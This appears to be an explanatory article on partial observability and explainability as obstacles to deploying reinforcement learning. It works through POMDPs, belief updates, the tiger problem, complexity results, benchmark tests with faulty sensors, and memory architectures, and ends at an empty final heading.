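# Explainability and partial observability as obstacles to deploying reinforcement learning

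## Reinforcement learning, hidden state and unexplained policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from rewards. Nobody tells the agent which action is right. It acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, adjusts, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The method has outperformed humans in games and other settings that a computer can simulate properly, but it has spread more slowly to working systems. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) attributes this largely to the gap between well-defined research problems and poorly defined real ones involving machines, patients and customers.

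This section covers two parts of that gap. An agent rarely observes everything that affects the outcome, a condition called partial observability. The people responsible for the agent also often cannot tell why it acts as it does, which is the problem of explainability.

### A car at a blocked crossing

*Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a simulation in which a self-driving car has to turn left across two lanes while parked trucks block part of its view. The researchers divided the road into a grid, traced lines of sight to find the cells that the trucks hid, and left any car in a hidden cell out of the agent's input. The agent chose an action every fifth of a second, for up to 300 steps, or 60 seconds, per attempt. The researchers had lengthened this limit to give the car time to creep forward and find a gap.

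The *state* is everything about the situation that bears on what happens next: where each vehicle is, how fast it is moving, what its driver means to do. The *actions*, in a simplified version, are to wait, to creep forward or to go. The *reward* is the score after each step. Suppose the designers give +1 for completing the turn, −10 for a collision and 0 for everything else (these numbers are only for illustration). What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards over time with later ones discounted:

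Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 for completing a turn is worth about 0.61 now if it arrives 50 steps later, and about 0.37 if it arrives 100 steps later. The discount therefore gives the car an incentive to turn sooner, which the collision penalty counteracts.

A *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, that the agent uses to pick its next action. A *value function* gives the expected return under a given policy. V(s) is the expected return from situation s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in that situation and following the policy afterwards. Many algorithms learn an estimate of Q and have the agent take the action with the highest estimate. For example, the car creeps if Q is 0.4 for creeping and −2 for going.

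The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), defined by five elements, ⟨S, A, p, r, γ⟩. It assumes that the present state and action contain all the information needed to predict the next state, so the past adds nothing. This would hold at the crossing if the agent received the full state, whether or not trucks were present. Because the agent does not, the model that fits is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds two elements, ⟨S, A, p, r, γ, X, O⟩. Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965.

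| Symbol | Meaning | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states | Position, speed and intention of every road user, including those behind the trucks |
| A | The possible actions | Wait, creep, go |
| p | Transition function: the probability of each next state, given the present state and action | How the traffic moves in the next fifth of a second |
| r | Reward function | +1 for the completed turn, −10 for a collision |
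| γ | Discount factor, between 0 and 1 | How much a quick turn is worth over a late one |
| X | The possible observations | What the sensors can report: the visible stretch of road |
| O | Observation function: the probability of each observation, given the state | No chance of reporting a car behind a truck, a small chance of missing one in plain view |

Some definitions of a POMDP also include a distribution over starting states. The hidden part of the state depends on the problem. In *Learning When to Drive in Intersections* (2019), it is the intent of other road users, which cameras cannot record even on a clear day. A POMDP can also be solved without reinforcement learning. Bouton and Cosgun (2017), in *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections*, model a junction without signals as a POMDP and solve it by planning, using random sampling of possible futures.

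Since one observation does not determine the state, a good policy must use the *history*, the sequence of observations and actions so far: hₜ = (x₁, a₁, …, xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, xₜ). It can use the history directly or summarize it as a *belief*, a probability for each possible state. Let b be the probability that a car is coming from behind the truck, and assume that going would then cause a crash. Ignoring the discount, the expected value of going now is (1 − b) × 1 + b × (−10) = 1 − 11b, which is positive only if b is below 1/11, or about 9 percent.

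Creeping forward can be better than either waiting or going because it gives the car a better view. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) demonstrates this, again with a planner rather than a learned policy. At a T-junction with parked trucks, a car whose planner accounted for future observations edged into the junction and then crossed. A baseline that ignored future observations got stuck before the junction every time.

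### Readable policies and after-the-fact explanations

Someone who wants to know why the car waited can get an answer in two ways. One is to give the car an *interpretable policy*, a rule that people can follow directly, such as "if less than 40 metres of road is visible to the left, creep; otherwise, go if the nearest car is more than four seconds away". The other is to keep the neural network and add a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces after training, such as a picture highlighting the parts of the camera image that most influenced the decision.

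Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention both routes. For the first, they cite Verma and colleagues, who searched for a short program that reproduces what a trained network does. The same program can belong to either route, depending on what the operator installs. If the program drives the car, it is the policy, so people can read the policy directly. If the network drives and the program only describes it, the program is a post-hoc explanation and may be wrong wherever the two disagree.

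Because an explanation can be wrong, its *faithfulness* must be distinguished from its persuasiveness. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what actually produced the behaviour, and persuasive if people find it convincing. It can have either property without the other. Suppose the highlighted picture marks a pedestrian on the far kerb. Most people would accept that as a reason to wait. But if the car still waits after an engineer deletes the pedestrian from the input, and goes once she deletes the edge of the truck, the explanation was persuasive and false. Engineers can detect this by intervening on the input, but not by asking people whether they like the explanation. An interpretable policy avoids the problem in one sense, since there is no separate explanation that could differ from the policy, though a reader can still misjudge what a readable rule will do in a situation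 she has not thought of.

### Nine obstacles to real-world use

The 2019 paper set out nine challenges that stand between reinforcement learning and working products. A larger team revised the work in 2020 and 2021. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, give the nine in this order:

1. Learning on the live system from few samples.
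2. Unknown and possibly long delays in actuators, sensors or rewards.
3. States and actions with very many dimensions.
4. Constraints that the agent must never, or hardly ever, violate.
5. Partial observability, which can also look like randomness or drift.
6. Rewards that combine several aims or specify them poorly.
7. The need to act quickly, at the pace of the system.
8. Learning offline from the logs of some other policy.
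9. Giving the system's operators policies that they can have explained to them.

The list of nine obstacles reflects the considered judgement of people who build reinforcement learning systems, mostly at Google and DeepMind. It is not based on a count of failed projects and does not rank the obstacles by how often each one causes a deployment to fail.

Partial observability is an obstacle because almost every real system has it. No sensor measures the wear on a motor joint or the build-up in a pipe, and a recommender system cannot observe what its user is thinking. This hidden state is seldom obvious. When a pump slowly loses efficiency, the agent's environment seems to follow changing rules, and a fleet of slightly different robots looks like one robot that behaves at random. Explainability matters because people own and operate these systems and want reassurance about what a controller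 is doing, particularly when it finds an unexpected way to do the job. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe hidden state in all three of their applications, but they raise explanation only for the two that act on people (medical decisions and recommendations) and not for the robot arm.

The 2020 team built simulated tests for eight of the nine challenges, including a test of partial observability in which sensors stick or drop out. They left out explainability because they saw no easy way to measure it objectively. The 2019 paper had suggested experiments with human users, which are slower, more expensive and harder to compare than simulated tests.

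### Where reinforcement learning is in use

None of this means that reinforcement learning stays in the laboratory. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, went through the public record looking for documented field use. He confirms video recommendation at YouTube, notifications and advertising bids at Meta, the matching of drivers to riders at DiDi, and video compression on part of YouTube's traffic, along with a few others. The largest recent case is at Alibaba, where by October 2025 a learned policy was ordering stock for all of the Tmall platform's products, more than 100,000 of them, across about twenty warehouses. Finance appears in his survey only as tests on historical data and healthcare not at all. (He sets robotics aside as outside his scope, so its absence from his table is no evidence either way.)

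Some of these systems run despite both obstacles because their builders designed around them. Meta's bidding agent observes its own campaign's spending and past bids but almost nothing of its competitors. The company uses neural networks to tune a couple of dozen numbers in a bidding formula it already trusted, then deploys the tuned formula without the networks. In two tests of roughly 50 billion ad impressions each, this raised the company's performance measure by 0.17 and 0.16 percent. At a Chinese budget hotel chain, managers would not act on a room allocation they could not explain, so the agent sets only the average discount, which managers can look up in a table, and a conventional optimiser does the rest. In a 2015 pilot at five hotels, revenue per available room rose by 11.8 percent relative to a composite of similar hotels.

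Rawat instead argues that medicine and finance are missing because people in those fields cannot cheaply or safely experiment on live decisions, often cannot randomise them, and wait too long for feedback. These reasons partly overlap with the two obstacles, and his survey cannot be used to determine how much of the absence each factor explains.

The other large use is training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its score becomes the reward. A newer variant takes its reward from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct. *Agent-R1* (2025) notes that developers built both methods largely around single responses or short stretches of reasoning. Rawat describes the early version at OpenAI as a one-step problem: the model answers a prompt, the answer gets a score, and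 the episode ends. The learning happens before release, with no live controller to supervise, and the agent has little to remember within a single step.

That changes once the model has to act over many steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the language model as the policy, which chooses actions and receives feedback from an environment. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) uses MDPs and POMDPs to distinguish this kind of training from the older kind. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) defines essentially the tuple above, with a policy that chooses actions based on the whole interaction history. A model that edits files on a computer receives the output of its last command but not the state of the machine.

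The claim that hidden state and opacity hold reinforcement learning back is weak for high-volume decisions where each mistake does little harm and the learned part runs inside a trusted system. It is much stronger where a policy acts live on something expensive or fragile and somebody has to answer for each action. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) still lists scientific interpretability as part of a research agenda for systems that interact with people and have little data to learn from.

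*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that ran the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. The storage tank's three temperature sensors cannot accurately measure how much heat it holds, because the water settles in layers. Over 90 simulated days, the agent delivered energy at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 8.8 for the existing rules. Over three days on the real plant, its energy cost 8.6 cents against 8.3, and its measured shortfall from the target supply temperature was 3.5 degrees against 1.1. Three days at one site, with different starting conditions for each controller, is weak evidence, and the team attributes the results to the mismatch between simulator and plant, not to the tank alone. The agent also repeatedly switched the storage between charging and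 discharging, and never turned on the second of two heat-and-power units. The team warns that operators may not accept behaviour so different from what they know, although it reports no measurement of acceptance.

### An agent that acts on what it remembers

At a crossing, partial observability can itself make a car's behaviour hard to explain, even if the car has no memory. In a simulation from *Integrating occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation* (2024), a car approached a junction cautiously because its planner allowed for vehicles outside its field of view. The caution was correct, and the car followed nearly the same path as a version that knew where every vehicle was. A bystander might see no reason for the braking, but could find the cause, a blocked view, by looking at the scene.

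When an agent has memory, its current observation may not be enough to explain its action. A car's camera could deliver the same image at two different moments, showing parked trucks, an empty lane and no one in sight. In the first, a van drove behind the trucks two seconds ago and has not come out. In the second, nothing has passed for a minute. An agent that keeps track might put the chance of a hidden car at 60 percent in the first case and 2 percent in the second, so by the arithmetic above it holds back in the first and can go in the second. An inspector who has only the two images sees identical scenes and opposite actions. The actions differ because of the agent's internal state, which in a neural network is a list of unlabelled numbers. Removing the memory would make the car easier to explain, but the car would then have to treat both moments alike, either pulling out in front of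 the van or waiting at an empty road.

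## How hidden state makes a trained policy fail

The car at the blocked crossing needed the probability that a vehicle was behind the trucks, which was 60 percent in one case and 2 percent in the other. An agent can calculate this probability from its past actions and observations if it has a model of how the situation changes and how often its sensors are wrong. An agent that acts on its latest observation alone loses the information in its earlier actions and observations.

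### Updating a belief

Suppose the agent holds a belief b, takes action a and receives observation x. It first *predicts* where things now stand, by running every possible state through the transition function and adding up the results:

b̄(s′) = Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

It then *corrects* the prediction according to how well each state accounts for the observation:

b′(s′) = O(x | s′, a) b̄(s′) / P(x | a, b)

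The correction is Bayes' rule. The new probability of a state is the chance of getting this observation in that state, times the state's probability before the observation, divided by the overall chance of the observation. That last quantity is the sum of O(x | s′, a) b̄(s′) over all states, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. (The observation function O depends on the action here as well as the state, because some actions, such as listening, produce better observations than others.)

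*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates the update with a robot in a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look identical to each other but different from the goal. The robot moves in the intended direction 90 percent of the time and in the opposite direction otherwise, and it stays where it is if it runs into a wall. It starts with a probability of one third on each ordinary square and moves east. The prediction for the four squares is 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30. The robot does not see the goal, so the correction sets the third number to zero and rescales the rest, which gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, the belief is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The robot has seen only ordinary squares, but it is now probably at the east end, because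 from the second square it would most likely have reached the goal.

The prediction step is easy to forget, and leaving it out gives a wrong belief whenever the state can change between observations. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) reports that an algorithm in an earlier version of the paper omitted the step by mistake.

A correctly computed belief contains everything in the history that is useful for choosing the next action, so two agents with different pasts but the same belief have the same best action.

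### The tiger problem

The standard small example, also from Kaelbling and colleagues, has an agent in front of two closed doors. A tiger is equally likely to be behind either one. The agent receives a reward of -100 for opening the tiger's door and +10 for opening the other. It can also listen, for a reward of -1, and it hears a growl from the correct side 85 percent of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door and the game starts again.

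Opening a door blind is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45. Now suppose the agent listens and hears a growl on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing, and the correction gives

b(left) = (0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

Opening the right-hand door is then worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the agent should keep it shut even though it is probably right about where the tiger is. A second growl from the left raises the belief that the tiger is there to 0.7225/(0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 0.97, and opening the right-hand door becomes worth about 6.7. If the second growl had come from the right instead, the belief would have returned to 0.5.

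| Growls so far | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Value of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −45 |
| Left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Left, left | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| Left, right | 0.50 | −45 |

This is why an agent cannot pick the most likely state and act as if it were true. After one growl, the most likely state is "tiger on the left", and the best action in that state is to open the right-hand door. But opening that door after only one growl has an expected loss of 6.5, because the tiger might be behind it.

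The best action also depends on how many moves remain. With one move left, the agent should open a door only if it is more than 90% sure which side the tiger is on, because only then does the expected reward of opening exceed the reward of −1 for listening. With two moves left, it should always listen first, even if it is nearly certain where the tiger is. If it opened a door immediately, the tiger would move, and the agent would have to make its last move with no idea where the tiger was.

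With discounting and no limit on the number of steps, the best policy is to listen until one side has two more growls than the other, then open the door on the side with fewer. Two growls in a row agree 74.5 percent of the time, and otherwise they cancel and the agent starts over. It therefore listens about 2.7 times on average before opening a door and, ignoring the discount, scores about 4 points per round.

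### What the latest observation leaves out

Now take away the agent's memory, so that its policy can use only the latest growl. When it hears "left", the growl before that may have been "left" too, in which case opening the right-hand door is worth 6.7. It may also have been "right", in which case opening is worth −45. The first case happens 74.5 percent of the time, and the average is

0.745 × 6.7 + 0.255 × (−45) ≈ −6.5

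which is the same figure as for a single growl. A learning algorithm that estimates Q from the latest observation would arrive at this average, however many rounds it played. More training makes the estimate more precise, but it cannot separate a good opportunity from a terrible one if both produce the same input.

The best fixed rule left to this agent is to listen forever and lose 1 point per step. Opening a door after every growl is much worse than the −6.5 suggests, because in this version of the game the agent also receives a random "left" or "right" signal after opening a door. Without memory, it cannot tell that signal from a real growl, so it keeps opening doors with no information about where the tiger is. Kaelbling and colleagues note that some randomness can help a memoryless agent in other settings, for example by getting a robot out of a loop of repeating the same wrong turn.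 It does not help with the tiger, because acting randomly provides no information about which door is safe.

The average also depends on how often each case occurs in training. At the crossing in the previous section, going was worthwhile if the chance of a hidden car was below about 9 percent. Suppose a van has just vanished behind the trucks in one in 20 such moments. A memoryless agent then faces an average chance of 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.02, or about 5 percent, and learns to go every time, even when a van has just vanished. If the two cases were equally common, the average would be 31 percent and the agent would learn to wait every time. A car trained where vans are rare and deployed where they are common would pull out far too often, even though its camera image and learned rule are the same.

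A policy that receives its full history may still use it poorly. Chattopadhayay and Halder make this argument about agents built on large language models, which usually receive a text log of their actions and observations. The observations left-right-left and right-left-left give the same belief about the tiger, but a language model may respond to them differently because the text differs. Chattopadhayay and Halder describe agents that commit too early on ambiguous evidence or become overconfident after one informative observation. They replaced the log with a belief calculated by a separate program, and report higher returns and more consistent decisions on the tiger problem and a simulated network attack. Their paper is a preprint by two independent researchers, and the program needs a correct model of the problem, which is easy to supply for one as small as the tiger problem.

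### How hard it is to find the best policy

A plan for an agent with hidden state has to specify what to do after every possible sequence of observations. With one step left in the tiger problem, the agent has three plans: open left, open right or listen. With two steps it has 27, because it needs a first action and then a second action for each of the two signals it might receive. Three steps allow 2,187 plans, four allow more than 14 million, and five allow more than 600 trillion. Most of these plans are useless. Kaelbling and colleagues found that only 5 of the 27 two-step plans are the best choice for at least one belief. The difficulty is finding the useful plans without checking all the others.

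Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that no efficient algorithm can find the best policy for every problem with hidden state, on assumptions that most computer scientists accept. If the agent sees the full state, an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as some fixed power of the size of the problem. If the agent sees only part of the state and acts for a limited number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. The problem is easier (NP-complete) if the agent receives no observations at all, perhaps because its plan is a single list of actions with no branches. They also showed that, even after any amount of advance computation, an agent would most likely be unable to follow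 the best policy using only polynomial time and memory as it acts.

The problem is harder when there is no limit on the number of steps. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* proves that no algorithm can always determine whether a policy exists that meets a given target, with or without discounting. Planning over long periods is still possible with discounting. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a long enough finite plan comes as close as desired to the best infinite one. In the tiger problem with a discount factor of 0.99, everything that happens after about 920 steps changes the return by less than 1 point, so a planner can ignore it with little loss. But the planner cannot always settle an exact comparison. If the best possible return exactly equals the target, ever closer approximations will never show whether the return is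 slightly above it.

Approximation has limits of its own when time is short. According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, several versions of the problem have no polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees a policy within a fixed factor, or a fixed amount, of the best one, unless widely held assumptions about complexity turn out to be false. Nor does it help much to insist on a small policy. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places the search for the best small policy in a lower class than PSPACE, but still a hard one, and finds that even the exact expected reward of a small policy that someone has already written down is hard to calculate. (An engineer would normally run the policy many times in a simulator and take the average, which gives an estimate and not the exact figure.)

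All of these results concern the worst case, so nobody should expect an efficient method that works on every problem with hidden state, but they give very little information about any particular pump or vehicle. The tiger problem, for example, is partially observable, yet its solution fits in one sentence. In 1998 the exact algorithm of Kaelbling and colleagues was impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations, but they found a very good approximate solution to a navigation problem with 89 states. Chattopadhayay and Halder list several later approximate planners that handle problems of useful size, mostly by considering only the beliefs an agent is likely to reach. These planners all need a model or a simulator. An agent that has to learn from experience starts without either, a difficulty the complexity results don't cover.

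An agent also needs a longer memory when its observations are less accurate. In the tiger problem, Kaelbling and colleagues find that if the growls are right 65 percent of the time instead of 85, the agent should wait until it has heard five more growls from one side than the other, instead of two more. No general formula based on the size of a problem gives the amount of memory the best policy will need.

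### Wear and faults that look like noise or drift

The drop from 85 to 65 percent is also a simple model of a sensor that wears out. Suppose an agent learned the two-growl rule when its hearing was good, and its hearing has since deteriorated without any signal to tell it so. It still opens a door when one side is two growls ahead, but it is now right 78 percent of the time instead of 97, and opening a door earns an average of −14.7 points instead of 6.7. Including the penalty for listening, the agent goes from making about 4 points per round to losing about 18, and it would do better never to open a door. The agent has a memory and applies its rule perfectly, but it fails because the rule treats the condition of the sensor as fixed, when that condition is part of the hidden state.

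The same thing happens when the hidden fact concerns the machine and not the sensor. Let w stand for the amount of wear on a pump. The next state really depends on the current state, the action and w. If w is missing from the agent's input, what the agent experiences is an average over the possible values:

p̂(s′ | s, a) = Σ_w P(w) p(s′ | s, a, w)

Suppose the ageing pump from the previous section delivers 10 litres on a certain setting when new and 7 when worn. In data from a fleet where half the pumps are worn, that setting produces 10 litres half the time and 7 the other half, apparently at random. In data from a single pump, the output falls gradually from 10 to 7 as the pump wears.

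How an engineer labels the problem affects what she does about it. If she treats the variation as noise, she trains one policy for the average pump, which may suit neither new pumps nor worn ones. If she treats it as drift, she keeps retraining the policy. If she treats it as hidden state, she can have the agent infer the wear from recent output, as it inferred the tiger's position from growls, and adjust the settings to match. The agent then needs some form of memory, such as a recurrent network, to carry information from one step to the next. The gap between a simulator and the real plant is also hidden state, because the sensor readings don't directly show that heat losses or friction differ from those in training.

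Hidden state is harmless if it doesn't change which action is best. In the simulated robots of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, the agent's ordinary input leaves out part of the physics simulator's internal state, and agents still control the robots very well. So the number of unobserved variables in a system is a poor guide to how badly a policy will do there, and it is more useful to ask whether observing them would have changed the policy's actions.

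### Tests with damaged sensors and altered bodies

In 2020, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues measured some of these effects on four simulated bodies: a cart that must swing a pole upright, a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The cart has 5 input values and 1 motor command, while the humanoid has 67 and 21. They trained two algorithms that were among the best available for such tasks. D4PG trains one network to estimate an action's return and another to choose actions with high estimated returns. The second network always gives the same output for the same input. DMPO samples several actions, gives more weight to the better ones and trains a policy that retains some randomness. They trained each algorithm five times from different random starting points, for 30,000 episodes each time, and generally reported the average score over the last 100 episodes.

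To imitate faulty sensors, the team made readings stick at their last value or drop out and be replaced by a default value. They varied how often this happened and how long it lasted. Both faults significantly reduced the final scores of both algorithms. At low levels, stuck sensors did less damage than dropped ones, although the agent was missing the same information in either case. A likely reason is that a joint angle from a moment ago is still nearly correct, while a default value can be far from the truth, and the agent has no flag marking it as false. The agents experienced these faults throughout training, so their scores were lower even after they had a chance to adapt.

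In a separate test, the team took D4PG policies trained under normal conditions and changed one physical property at a time, such as pole length, ground friction or joint damping. In many cases the policy failed completely. They then trained new agents on bodies that changed from one episode to the next. In one version the changes were random. In the other, a property rose gradually to a limit and then returned to its starting value, like a part that wears out and is then replaced. On all four bodies, agents learned more slowly as the range of change widened. The widest range for the pole was 0.3 to 3 times its normal length, much more than wear would change most machines.

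Finally, the team combined the obstacles. Even the easy setting delayed actions and observations by 3 steps and rewards by 10, added noise, gave sensors a 1 percent chance of sticking or dropping out for a single step, slightly varied the body and padded the input with 10 meaningless numbers. The hard setting used delays of 9 steps, rewards 40 steps late, sensor faults lasting 10 steps and 50 meaningless inputs. The average scores were:

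| Algorithm and setting | Cart and pole | Walker | Four-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4PG, no obstacles | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| D4PG, easy | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| D4PG, medium | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1.3 |
| D4PG, hard | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1.3 |
| DMPO, no obstacles | 859 | 978 | 998 | 788 |
| DMPO, easy | 464 | 474 | 568 | 1.3 |
| DMPO, medium | 156 | 65 | 180 | 1.3 |
| DMPO, hard | 138 | 63 | 145 | 1.4 |

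With D4PG, the humanoid's score fell from 934 to 103 in the easy setting and to 1.3 in the medium one. The drop in the easy setting is striking because the team had chosen the easy version of each obstacle so that the algorithms still scored close to their best when they faced it alone. The four-legged robot held up best, probably because it is the most stable of the four and so less likely to tip over after a wrong movement.

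The table doesn't show how much of the drop in performance came from hidden state. Stuck sensors, noisy readings, altered bodies and delayed observations all hide information the agent needs in order to act. Delayed observations do this by showing the agent where its body was rather than where it is. Late rewards and meaningless inputs make learning harder but don't hide any of that information. Separating these effects would require removing one obstacle at a time from the combination and training again.

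These results also date from 2020, and the agents were not designed to handle any of these problems. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues call the agents naive in this respect and offer the scores as a baseline for others to improve on. The scores show how quickly a good policy of that period could fail under several mild faults at once, but they are not an estimate of how much performance a newer agent with a memory would lose.

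## How agents use memory to make up for missing observations

The agents that lost most of their score to faulty sensors and altered bodies had no memory designed to handle these problems. Designers can add such memory in several ways. The simplest is to store a few raw observations, and the most demanding is to maintain an exact belief about the hidden state, which requires a model of that state. The choice depends largely on how long ago the agent observed the useful information and whether designers can specify such a model.

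### Keeping the last few observations

A single frame of a video game shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving. DQN, a DeepMind system that learned to play Atari games from the screen, therefore took four consecutive frames as its input, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recount. At each step the agent drops the oldest frame and adds the newest. The agent doesn't have to learn how to remember, and the only drawback is an input four times as large.

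Stacking frames fails when the useful observation is older than the oldest frame in the stack. The car at the blocked crossing acts every fifth of a second, so four frames go back only 0.6 seconds. It would need 11 frames to notice that a van went behind the trucks two seconds ago.

Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, built ten small games, each with one version that shows the full state and another that hides part of it. In two of them (Breakout with a disappearing ball, and an obstacle course with flickering obstacles), the reward depends only on a fixed number of recent steps, so the agent can manage with a long enough stack of recent observations. In the other eight, including Battleship and Minesweeper, the relevant past grows with the length of the game, so no stack of fixed length is enough.

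### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network replaces the raw frames with a list of numbers, h, whose length never changes. At each step it calculates a new list from the old one and the latest observation: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ). The policy then reads h. In a common design, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), the network proposes new contents h̃ and mixes them with the old:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ

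The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and z is a list of "gates" between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the observation and its old memory. A gate of 0 keeps the old entry and a gate of 1 replaces it. So a network could learn to keep a trace of the van while the camera shows an empty road, and to drop it when the van comes out. The LSTM, an older design, has a separate gate for forgetting.

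Hausknecht and Stone added an LSTM to DQN in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015). Their network received one frame at a time but could still match a DQN that received stacked frames. They found that recurrence narrowed the gap between action values estimated from observations and those estimated from the true state. Zhu, Li and colleagues also fed the agent's past actions into the memory in *On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (2017). In the tiger problem, for example, an agent has to remember that it opened a door so it can ignore the meaningless signal that follows.

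A recurrent network takes little compute to run, because the size of its memory and the work per step stay the same however long the episode lasts. Training is harder because the algorithm has to trace each error back through many earlier updates to its memory. Engineers usually limit this to a fixed number of steps. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning vs Deep Q-Learning* (2019) describes the recurrent network as "trickier and longer to train".

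The memory can also fade. A newer design, the linear recurrent unit (LRU), multiplies each memory entry by a fixed factor at every step before adding the new input. With a factor of 0.99, the trace of an observation shrinks to 28 percent of its original size after 128 steps and 0.6 percent after 512.

In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) measured how long these memories last. Their agent saw a single bit, then a run of blank observations, and had to report the bit at the end. The GRU was always right at delays of up to 128 steps, and the LRU at up to 512. They then froze the recurrent units at their random starting values and trained only the layers around them. The frozen GRU was still always right at up to 128 steps, and the frozen LRU at up to 256. On 18 other memory tasks, the frozen LRU scored 0.464 and the trained one 0.458,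 while the frozen GRU reached about 89 percent of the trained GRU's score.

A random network scrambles the history but evidently leaves enough of it for the trained layers to use. In these tasks, an agent therefore learns more about how to read its memory than about how to store things. This probably doesn't hold for every task, since Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which frozen networks failed at counting.

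### Transformers, and replacing what is out of date

A transformer keeps a window of past inputs and calculates at each step how much weight to give each one. An observation from 200 steps ago can affect the action as directly as the most recent one. Storage and computation per step grow with the length of the window, and the agent loses anything older than the window.

Remembering is only half of the job, because old information can become wrong. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a maze made of a series of corridors. At the start of each corridor the agent sees a cue, left or right, which it must follow at the far end. The next cue replaces it. An attempt succeeds only if every turn is correct. With corridors of random length, up to 10 steps, the success rates were:

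| Corridors | Guessing every turn | LSTM | Transformer (GTrXL) | Fading memory (FFM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

FFM stores traces that decay over time. It got perfect scores in seven of eight settings when every corridor had the same length, so it may have learned the timing of the maze instead of a general way to replace old cues. The LSTM was more flexible, which the paper attributes to its trainable forgetting.

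The transformer did little better than guessing even with a single corridor, where it had nothing to replace. Its window covered the whole episode, so the cue was available, but the agent didn't learn to use it. The team suspects that rewards were too rare, because the same transformer succeeded every time on a simple grid task with frequent rewards and penalties. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni et al., 2023) also supports a distinction between storing information and learning from it. It found that transformers could recall observations from 1,500 steps earlier but were no better than recurrent networks at working out which past action had led to a delayed reward.

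No design performed best on every task. The LSTM succeeded only about half the time on the simple grid task. In a harder version with three coloured cubes that sometimes jumped to new positions, every agent scored zero.

These comparisons can also mislead, because a higher score need not come from better memory. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) hid positions or velocities from simulated robots. Recurrent agents often beat memoryless agents that saw the full state, so something other than missing information must have limited the memoryless agents. A fairer test compares the returns of the same agent, memory included, with and without access to the full state, as Wang and colleagues (2025) do.

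### How little memory would do

A policy may need to remember far less than it has seen. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability*, calculate the smallest memory that lets an agent reproduce a given expert's behaviour. For example, a robot might see which side to grasp an object from and which of two slots to put it in, and then have to wait. While it waits, it must remember both facts, which takes 2 bits, even though neither affects what it does yet. After the grasp it needs 1 bit, and after placing the object it needs none. If the robot will see again which slot to use before placing the object, it doesn't have to remember the slot.

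The calculation shows how much memory a task needs, but a memory of that size can still be hard to learn. One task needed at least eight memory states. None of 24 training runs learned a sufficient memory with exactly eight states, but 15 runs did with 16 states and 23 did with 24. Spare capacity seems to help training even when the finished policy doesn't need it. Long delays also made learning harder. In a recall task with a delay of 100 steps, none of the 32 runs that had to hold two or three bits succeeded. These memories were deliberately compact, and an ordinary GRU with 128 entries was more reliable on a related maze.

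### Learned and exact beliefs

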